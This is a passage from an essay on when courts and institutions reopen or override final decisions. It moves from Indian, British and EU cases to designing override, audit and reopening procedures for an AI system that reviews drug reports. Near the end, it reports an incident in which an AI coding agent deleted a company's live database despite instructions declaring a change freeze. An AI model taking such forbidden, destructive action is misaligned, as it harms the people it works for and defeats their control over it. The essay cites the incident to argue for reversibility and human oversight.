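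A senior lawyer must certify that the petition meets these requirements. It then goes to the Court's three most senior judges and to the judges who gave the original ruling, if they are available. This mixture is a sensible compromise because the original judges know the case and the others have no mistake to defend.

The Supreme Court of India has held that a curative petition has no fixed deadline but must be filed within a reasonable time. Most curative petitions fail quickly. In *Puspha L. Tolani v. Directorate of Revenue Intelligence & Ors* (2025), the judges wrote only a few lines, stating that they had read the papers and found no case within the *Hurra* grounds. That petition was number 214 among the year's civil curative petitions. By the Ministry of Law and Justice's count, the Court allowed only three curative petitions from 2010 to July 2021, all of them criminal.

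A case's importance alone is not enough to reopen a final decision. In 2010, the Indian government asked for more compensation for victims of the Bhopal gas disaster, 21 years after the settlement. Five judges refused in 2023 because the government had shown neither fraud nor a gross miscarriage of justice, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Curative Petitions*. They feared that agreeing would open a "Pandora's box".

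### The Delhi Metro ruling

A year later, the Court allowed a curative petition in a commercial dispute, *Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Ltd. v. Delhi Airport Metro Express Pvt. Ltd* (Chandrachud, 2024). A private company had won a contract in 2008 to run the metro line to Delhi's airport. In July 2012 the company stopped the trains and gave the state-owned metro corporation 90 days to repair eight defects. In October it terminated the contract. Three arbitrators upheld the termination in 2017 and awarded the company about 30 billion rupees (roughly $360 million) plus interest.

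A High Court judge upheld the award, but two other judges of the same court set it aside in part. In 2021 two Supreme Court judges restored it, and the Court dismissed a review petition ten weeks later. The curative petition went to three judges, including Chief Justice Chandrachud.

The contract let the company leave only if the corporation had failed to cure a serious breach or to take "effective steps" toward curing it. The arbitrators treated unfinished repairs as proof of failure and never explained why the steps taken were ineffective. They also dismissed as irrelevant a safety commissioner's certificate that allowed the trains to run again at reduced speed in January 2013. Chandrachud wrote that the 2021 judgment repeated these mistakes and caused a grave miscarriage of justice. The Court ended enforcement of the award and ordered the return of what the corporation had paid.

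The contract had always contained the words "effective steps", so the petition rested on more than a change of opinion. But the judgment doesn't prove that the corporation should have won. Chandrachud accepts that the arbitrators could have found the repairs ineffective if they had given reasons. He also writes that no reasonable person could have read the contract as the arbitrators did, although three judges had accepted their reading. In all, three arbitrators and three judges sided with the company, and five judges sided with the corporation.

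Neither ground named in *Hurra* applied, because both sides had had a full hearing and nobody alleged bias. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Steps Forward, One Step Back?* reports concern about the ruling. Although it came in the fifth round of challenge, Chandrachud warned that curative petitions should not become "a fourth or fifth stage of court intervention" in arbitration.

### One confession, two results

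Surendra Koli, a domestic servant in Noida, near Delhi, had a stronger case for reopening. Police found the remains of missing women and children in Noida in 2006. Thirteen trials followed, all based on the same confession and discoveries of remains. *Surendra Koli v. The State of Uttar Pradesh & Anr* (Nath, 2025) recounts that the Supreme Court upheld one conviction and death sentence in 2011 and refused a review in 2014. A lower court later reduced the sentence to life in prison.

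In 2023 the High Court acquitted Koli in the other twelve cases. He had confessed after about 60 days in police custody without meaningful legal help. The police claimed that he had led them to the remains, but people were already digging there when he arrived. The Supreme Court affirmed the twelve acquittals in July 2025. Koli remained in prison for the thirteenth case because of the same confession that the courts had rejected in the other twelve.

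According to *Nithari Killings* (Shrivastava, 2025), the Court set aside the last conviction that November. The contradiction alone didn't show which result was wrong, but the judges could point to defects in the confession that had already existed in 2011. The earlier review had failed because the judges hearing it declined to reconsider whether the confession was voluntary.

### The judgments recalled in 2025

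The Court also reversed itself outside the curative procedure. The Wire's *Supreme Court reversed eight of its own judgments in 2025* (2026) counts modifications and a temporary stay along with full recalls. The Court's reasons varied widely in the cases that ThePrint's *When final judgement isn’t final* (2025) describes. It withdrew one order because a local politician had hidden that he had already lost his post in a no-confidence vote. It recalled a judgment that would have liquidated a steel company, partly because the judgment attributed arguments to the lawyers that they had never made. Anyone could check these two faults, but the Court also softened an order to confine Delhi's stray dogs, 11 days after issuing it, because it was "too harsh", which is mostly a matter of opinion. Its better reason was that the order conflicted with existing rules on returning sterilized dogs to their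 neighborhoods.

The most disputed recall concerned building projects that had started without environmental clearance. On May 16, 2025, Justices Oka and Bhuyan struck down two government measures that let such projects obtain clearance afterward. Oka retired eight days later. Mehrotra (2025), in *Five cracks in finality*, writes that developers' petitions then went to three judges, although a review should have had two, like the original case. In November the chief justice and the other new judge voted to recall the judgment, and Bhuyan dissented. A bench of only Bhuyan and the chief justice would have split 1–1.

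The majority worried that the May judgment would force the demolition of public works, including a finished hospital. One majority judge also objected that the judgment had ignored three earlier rulings, according to SCC Online's *Ex-Post Environmental Clearances*. Bhuyan pointed out that the environment ministry had not asked for a review.

A third bench gave the final judgment in July 2026 (Supreme Court Observer, *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception*, 2026). It held that projects need clearance before they start. It upheld a 2017 measure that had given violators six months to apply, and struck down a 2021 measure that had extended this relief indefinitely. Clearances already granted stayed in force. The judges also found that the three rulings the Court had ignored in May 2025 were at least partly wrong, so ignoring them was a real fault but weak evidence that the May result was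 mistaken. Fourteen months after the May judgment, the Court reached a result close to Bhuyan's suggestion that it could help the affected projects by clarifying one paragraph, without recalling the whole judgment.

Two of the Court's judges, Dipankar Datta and A.G. Masih, objected to the trend in November 2025, when they declined to relax a bail condition for a murder defendant. The defendant had asked them a few months after the retirement of a judge who had refused the same request. According to Supreme Court Observer's *When benches start undoing benches*, they cited Jackson's line about infallibility and wrote that overturning a verdict "does not necessarily mean that justice is better served". Their concern applies more strongly in India than in the United States, where all nine justices normally sit together. India's 34 judges usually sit in twos and threes, and the chief justice decides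 who hears each case, so a losing party can hope for different judges without waiting for anyone to retire.

Sunil Fernandes, a lawyer quoted by ThePrint, defends the recalls by arguing that the Court needs flexibility because it can see how its rulings work in practice. That is a good reason to change a rule but a weaker one for letting a new bench undo a recent judgment, since almost any ruling has effects that somebody dislikes.

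### The House of Lords changes a rule and reopens a case

In July 1966 the law lords gave up their 1898 rule that their own precedents bound them. They said they would still normally follow those precedents, but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They promised to bear in mind the danger of disturbing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

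The 1966 statement lets judges change a rule without reopening the case that created it. In 1985 the law lords held that Bernadette Ryan, who bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, was not guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods, because nobody had proved that it was stolen. The legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked the decision, and a year later, in *R v Shivpuri*, the law lords overruled it. They upheld the conviction of a man who had carried a harmless powder that he took for an illegal drug, but Ryan's acquittal stood. Lord Bridge, who wrote the leading opinion, had been in the majority in Ryan's case and admitted the mistake. He had changed his mind after reading Williams's criticism, so the overruling was not just the result of a change of judges.

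The law lords reopened one of their own decisions in December 1998. Three weeks earlier they had ruled 3–2 that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest in Britain on a Spanish extradition request. Amnesty International had taken part in the hearing. Lord Hoffmann, who was in the majority, chaired a charity that Amnesty controlled and had not told Pinochet's lawyers. Five other law lords unanimously set the ruling aside, without needing to find that Hoffmann was actually biased or that the ruling was wrong. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that the House would reopen an appeal only if a party had suffered an unfair procedure through no fault of their own, and never just because the first order seemed mistaken.

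Seven law lords reheard the case and ruled 6–1 in March 1999 that Pinochet could still face extradition, but only on far fewer charges. The fairer hearing partly changed the result, but that doesn't show that Hoffmann's connection had affected the first decision.

### A commission that sends cases back

The Criminal Cases Review Commission is an independent public body that investigates possible wrongful convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It began work in 1997, after a series of notorious miscarriages of justice. It can obtain documents and order forensic tests, which helps when the trial record is false or incomplete. It can't overturn a conviction itself, but it can refer the case to an appeal court, which must then hear it.

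The commission may refer a conviction if there is a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold it. Except in unusual cases, that possibility must rest on evidence or an argument that the courts have not heard, and the convicted person must already have tried to appeal. By early 2025 the commission had received more than 30,000 applications and referred under 3 percent of them. About 70 percent of the referred appeals succeeded.

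That success rate doesn't show how many wrongful convictions the commission missed, because a commission that refers only the strongest cases will usually win. The test also requires the commission to predict what the court will do. If the judges trust eyewitnesses too much, for example, a commission that predicts their rulings accurately will repeat their blind spot in its decisions.

Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a 2003 rape he did not commit. By 2007 scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. The commission still declined to refer his case to the Court of Appeal in 2012 and 2020, and didn't order further testing that could have helped him. It referred the case in January 2023, after the charity Appeal obtained new DNA evidence, and the court quashed the conviction that July. Chris Henley, a barrister who reviewed the commission's handling of the case,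 concluded in 2024 that it had failed Malkinson and missed chances to clear him years earlier. The commission's chair resigned in January 2025.

The next month the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, provisionally proposed a new test. The Criminal Cases Review Commission would refer a case when it thought the conviction might be unsafe, without having to predict the court's view. More referrals would probably fail under this test, but judges would have to consider cases that the review commission now filters out. Malkinson's case shows the limits of such a change, because no referral test helps if the review commission doesn't look for the evidence.

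### Parliament and the Horizon convictions

From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them, and many pleaded guilty.

A legal presumption made these cases hard to defend. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. Branch managers could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the data and the Post Office failed to disclose known faults. The presumption was a shared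 cause of error across the courts, since each one started by trusting the same software.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions that the Review Commission had referred. But by the start of 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100. Many of the other people convicted had not appealed, some because they no longer trusted the legal system. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 then quashed hundreds of convictions on one day that May, without requiring anyone to apply. It covered specified offences allegedly committed in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 1996 and 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own law.

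Critics mainly objected that Parliament had done the courts' work. If legislators can declare convictions void, a later majority could do the same for its political allies. Ministers replied that the scandal was exceptional and that the Act set no precedent. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, so that Parliament would not directly contradict the judges. Ministers also accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people, and required anyone claiming compensation to sign a statement of innocence.

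The Act was defensible because the convictions shared a known source of false evidence and the courts were correcting them slowly. A law that cleared named individuals, or a group linked only by public sympathy, would have neither justification. The Act corrected the convictions but left the presumption about computers in place, and the Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on changing it until January 2025.

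Constitutional amendment is usually the slowest path. The United States reversed *Dred Scott* by amendment in 1868, eleven years after the decision, with a civil war in between. India moved faster after its Supreme Court held in 1976 that the government could suspend fundamental rights during an emergency. Venkatasubramanian credits the 44th Amendment, adopted two years later, with implicitly setting that judgment aside. The Court itself did not overrule the judgment until 2017.

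### The case for finality

Kumar quotes a classic defense of finality given in 1940 by Maurice Gwyer, chief justice of the court that preceded India's Supreme Court. Gwyer admitted that refusing to reopen cases would sometimes be hard on individuals, but he thought this harm was small compared with the harm of casting doubt on every decision of a final court.

One reason not to reopen final decisions is that people rely on them. This reason is strongest for old contracts and property settlements and weaker for convictions, since few people make plans that depend on a prisoner staying in prison, although victims have an interest in seeing a case end. Courts can also limit the harm to people who relied on a rule by changing it only for the future, as India's Supreme Court did when it left existing environmental clearances in place.

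Courts also have limited time, and nearly every losing party would like another hearing. This supports simple screening, such as the senior lawyer's certificate in India, but not a screen so strict that it blocks a case like Malkinson's twice.

The most important reason to limit the grounds for reopening is that the next decision may be no better. Suppose a court decides 80 of every 100 cases correctly, and a second bench is equally accurate and makes independent errors. If the second bench decides all 100 again and its decisions replace the first ones, 80 are still right, after twice the work. Now suppose the court reopens a case only on a ground that is present in half of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones. It reopens 14 cases, 10 of which were wrongly decided. The second bench corrects 8 of those 10 and gets about 1 of the other 4 wrong, so about 87 of the 100 are now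 right.

The judges who rehear a case are no wiser than those who first decided it, so any gain from reopening a decision comes from the ground for reopening it. A good ground is therefore one that people can check without asking how the new judges would have decided, such as a concealed fact, an undisclosed interest, an overlooked law or two incompatible judgments on the same evidence. Such strict grounds will leave some bad decisions standing, such as the Dutch court's all-or-nothing rule, which involved no hidden fact or biased judge. A court can correct that sort of error more safely by changing the rule for later cases and then deciding separately whom to compensate.

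Irreversible punishments justify reopening final decisions more readily. In 1975 an Indian High Court upheld death sentences on three men who had played similar parts in the same four murders. Venkatasubramanian recounts that their appeals went to separate Supreme Court benches. One bench spared Kashmira Singh. Others rejected the appeals of Jeeta Singh and Harbans Singh, and the Court also refused Harbans Singh a review. Harbans Singh applied again, asking for the same treatment as Kashmira Singh. The Court stayed his execution and recommended clemency, which he received, but Jeeta Singh was hanged.

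## Reopening and overriding the final decision in an AI review stack

India's Supreme Court stayed Harbans Singh's execution while it considered what his punishment should be. A company that releases drug reports likewise needs the power both to override a final decision and to reopen it. Overriding a decision means setting it aside or stopping its effect, without having to decide the case again. Reopening it means considering it afresh and possibly changing it.

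### When to stop a report and when to decide it again

Suppose the arbiter has released a report concluding that the drug prevents strokes, and a hospital plans to switch its patients to the drug on Monday. On Friday a doctor tells the company that the report's stroke count looks wrong. Checking the count against the clinical trial's data will take two weeks, but the company can suspend the report that afternoon.

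Suspending the report can make sense even if the company thinks the doctor is probably wrong. If suspending a sound report costs $500 in delay and suspending a false one prevents $5,000 of harm, suspension is worthwhile on average whenever the chance that the report is false is above 1 in 11.

But an override leaves the hospital without an answer and doesn't correct other reports that contain the same wrong count. Somebody has to reopen the report, find the right count and check other reports for the wrong one. If nobody is about to act on a report, the company can reopen it without overriding it first. An override without reopening makes sense when there is a good reason to reject a whole group of decisions at once, as Parliament did when it quashed the Horizon convictions without retrying anyone.

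### Errors that no reviewer disputes

A company can't reopen every report, so it needs a way to choose. In the example stack, a single objection stops a report, so every released report has unanimous approval. The common method of calling in a person whenever reviewers disagree therefore can't identify which released reports to reopen.

The idea works better where a majority decides, but it still misses shared errors. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested it on prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody must later decide what happened. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions that the market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, all three read the same packet of up to ten web sources. Their majority vote was right 82.9 percent of the time, barely better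 than the best single model's 82.4 percent.

Kota then looked for answers that a market could safely accept without asking a person. The proposed rule accepts an answer only if all three models agree and their average stated confidence is high, which here means above the median of 0.91. The number of wrong answers in each group follows from the accuracy rates Kota reports:

| Models' answers | Questions | Wrong answers |
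|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 89 |

Sending only the split votes to a person would have let through 114 of the 203 errors. Kota's full rule lets through only 12, so 97.9 percent of the answers it accepts are right. Most of the improvement comes from also using the models' stated confidence. But people have to decide the other 626 questions, more than half of the total.

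The rule may do worse on new questions, because Kota chose the cutoff and measured the results on the same data. Kota also did not test how well people would decide the questions sent to them. The models had to answer yes or no even when their sources were inadequate. Kota suggests letting them abstain, which might reveal uncertainty in some cases where they would otherwise all give the same wrong answer.

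Model confidence is a weak safeguard when nothing prompts the models to lower it. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but the ten sources named only other hosts, so all three models answered no. Another question asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A better search would have corrected the Powell answer. In the Medicaid case, the models had the figures they needed but all read them too cautiously.

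### What a random audit adds

Suppose the company has released 100,000 reports that every reviewer approved. With the common cause from the earlier example, 1.24 percent of them, or 1,240, are false. Disagreement flags none of these. If the company picks 500 reports at random and audits them with a method that detects 80 percent of errors, it should find about five false ones:

500 × 0.0124 × 0.8 ≈ 5

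The audit caught only five of an estimated 1,240 false reports, so it is more useful for revealing a problem with the reviewers than for catching individual false reports. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, the audit would probably have found none, so finding five is strong evidence that the reviewers share a weakness. Five errors give only a rough idea of the size of that weakness, since the true number of false reports could easily be anywhere from 400 to 2,900.

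The audit will also raise false alarms. An auditor who wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound reports would flag about five sound reports too, so half of the objections would be mistaken. The company has to check each objection against the original data before drawing any conclusion.

The largest gain comes from tracing the errors to their source. Suppose all five false reports repeat a figure from the same retracted paper, 3,000 of the released reports cite that paper, and it caused nearly all of the false ones. Reviewing those 3,000 reports again, with the same 80 percent detection rate, would find about 990 false reports. Auditing another 3,000 at random would find about 30. If the errors had no common source, the company could find more of them only by auditing more reports.

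### A procedure for reopening reports

The company can trace an error only if it has kept the right records. For each report, it should save the full text of the sources, the version and instructions of every model, and each verdict with the reasons given. A link to a source isn't enough, because web pages change. In the register of web pages that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, 298 pages changed between visits. All but four kept the same length, so a program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each record to show whether the system finished reading the source, what larger set the source came from, and what the system left out.

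People who made a mistake may be tempted to edit the log that reveals it. A digital fingerprint of the log, held by an outside party, makes later changes detectable, but it can't show that a record was false from the start.

The company should decide in advance what will cause it to reopen a report, and which other reports it will then review:

| Trigger | Example | Reports to review again |
|---|---|---|
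| New evidence | A journal retracts a clinical trial | Every report that used the trial |
| Complaint | A doctor disputes a stroke count | That report, then any others with the same count |
| Random audit | An auditor finds that a model misread a table | Reports that use similar tables |
| Flaw in a model | Tests show that a reviewer ignores footnotes | Every report that this reviewer passed |

The last row can cover a very large number of reports. If the flawed reviewer passed all 100,000, the company could start with those whose sources have important footnotes, and audit a random sample of the rest to see whether it needs to go further.

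A provision in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, shows how to write such triggers. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the act, can close a case against a company in return for binding promises. It may reopen the case, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have materially changed, or if the company broke its promises or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. People can check all of these conditions, but they don't include a plain misjudgment by the AI Office. For drug reports, a random audit can catch such misjudgments because it doesn't require anyone to suspect a mistake first.

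Whoever reviews a reopened report should use different sources or methods from the original reviewers, and should see any new evidence but not the old verdict. Kota also tested a system in which the three models read one another's reasoning and could then change their answers. They changed 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments for this system's low accuracy of 76 percent. But a net loss of two correct answers can't explain a drop of about 7 percentage points, so the models' answers must have been worse before they read each other's reasoning. Reading other opinions still brought no overall benefit, which is a reason to withhold the old verdict from the new reviewer.

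If the new reviewer disagrees with the arbiter, the company shouldn't simply replace the old verdict with the new one. The trial's data can settle a dispute over a stroke count. If the dispute is over whether the drug is "promising", the company can publish both views and mark the conclusion as disputed.

Reopening a decision comes too late if it has already led to an irreversible action. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much a machine may do without approval. He cites a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. The company limited the damage by recovering the data from a stored copy. The agent's maker responded by separating test data from live data and improving recovery.

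The company can require a waiting period before actions that nobody can undo. Some prediction markets already use one. In UMA's system, which Kota describes, a proposed outcome takes effect if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5 percent of proposals, and a vote then settles each dispute in two to four days. Traders have a reason to look for mistakes because they have money at stake, but a hospital that receives a drug report may lack the time and data to check it. The company should therefore use the waiting period to run its own checks on reports that will lead to irreversible decisions.

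### What current rules and proposals require

European law gives people more power to override AI decisions than to have them reopened. The AI Act's main rule on override, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits. People overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

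In July 2026, the European Union postponed this rule until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. By October, only one of these standards had appeared.

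Article 14 doesn't require a search for similar errors after an override. Another part of the act could prompt one, because suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after they go on the market, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes. Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. Even with separate verification, two people may make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

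The right to contest a decision comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

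To contest a decision, people need to know how it was made. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it, for most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, argues that this right may make little practical difference, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar right. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

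These rights would have helped the Dutch parents only partly if a machine had decided their childcare allowances. Each parent would have had to contest a separate decision, as parents did in the courts, and winning one case would not have reopened the others. The rights would probably not help patients who take a drug because of a false report, since the report isn't a decision about any of them.

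Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In September 2026 it published a draft code for its models, and in October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This power matters most when a model is deleting files or sending payments. It would do little about a false drug report, because the model finishes its work before anyone is likely to notice the mistake.

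### Whether people override the right decisions

One objection to relying on human override is that people defer to the machine. The AI Act responds mainly by trying to make them aware of this tendency, called automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the act for focusing on the companies that supply AI systems, because this focus doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A warning about over-reliance won't help a doctor who has two minutes to approve each report. Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. A study by Bansal and colleagues, which Kota cites, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Teams of people and AI did no better with explanations than when the people saw only the AI's confidence.

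Ghanem proposes comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If the company plants 40 false reports among 2,000 and the doctor approves all 2,000, the doctor is not really reviewing them. Ghanem also predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every one, but he hasn't tested this. In the example with 100,000 reports, the audit catches far more errors, but only because following up on it leads the company to the retracted paper. The audit of 500 reports itself finds about 5 false ones, while a tired doctor who had to approve every report and caught just 1 percent of the errors would find about 12.

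The opposite worry is that people will override correct verdicts. The damage depends on how often the machine is wrong. On Kota's 211 split votes, a person who catches 80 percent of wrong answers but also overturns half of the right ones would correct about 71 answers and overturn about 61 correct ones, a small improvement. On the 563 unanimous, high-confidence answers, the same person would correct about 10 and overturn about 275 correct ones.

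A person who reviews the company's released reports and catches 80 percent of the errors does more good than harm only if they wrongly withdraw fewer than about 1 percent of the sound reports. This assumes that withdrawing a sound report does as much harm as leaving a false one in place. If it does a tenth as much harm, the limit rises to about 10 percent. A temporary suspension does less harm than a permanent withdrawal, so the company can let people suspend a report on reasonable suspicion but require evidence before they withdraw it permanently.

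To find out whether its own people improve the results, the company should follow up each override until it knows the right answer. If 30 of 50 overrides corrected an error and 20 blocked a sound report, the overrides reduced the number of mistakes by 10. The company should also follow up a sample of the reports that people let stand, to find errors they missed.

### Whether the override creates a new apex

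The most basic objection is that whoever holds the override now makes the final decision, and can also be wrong. This would be true of a safety officer who can stop any report. Adding someone to supervise the officer only moves the problem up a level because, as Hart said of appeals, the process has to end with somebody.

This is correct, but the officer doesn't need all of the arbiter's power. The company can let the officer stop a report without letting the officer approve one or rewrite its conclusions. It can also make each suspension expire after two weeks unless a separate reviewer finds an error. A mistaken officer could then delay a sound report but couldn't release a false one that the arbiter had returned. But if a report warns that the drug causes dangerous bleeding, suspending it leaves patients at risk, so the company should publish such a warning with a note that it is under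 review.

A new apex also adds protection if it fails for different reasons from the old one. Ghanem argues that an attacker who corrupts the models also compromises every check that runs on them, so the power to halt the system has to come from outside the models. A simple program could stop all releases when, for example, the number of complaints doubles in a day. But someone has to choose that threshold and answer for it, so the program doesn't end the regress either. Ghanem gives this responsibility to a named person who is independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

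That officer can still share a blind spot with the models, for example by trusting the same retracted paper. The company can't prevent this by adding more officials above the officer, but it can keep the officer's decisions open to new evidence. The random audit should include complaints that the officer rejected as well as reports that nobody complained about.
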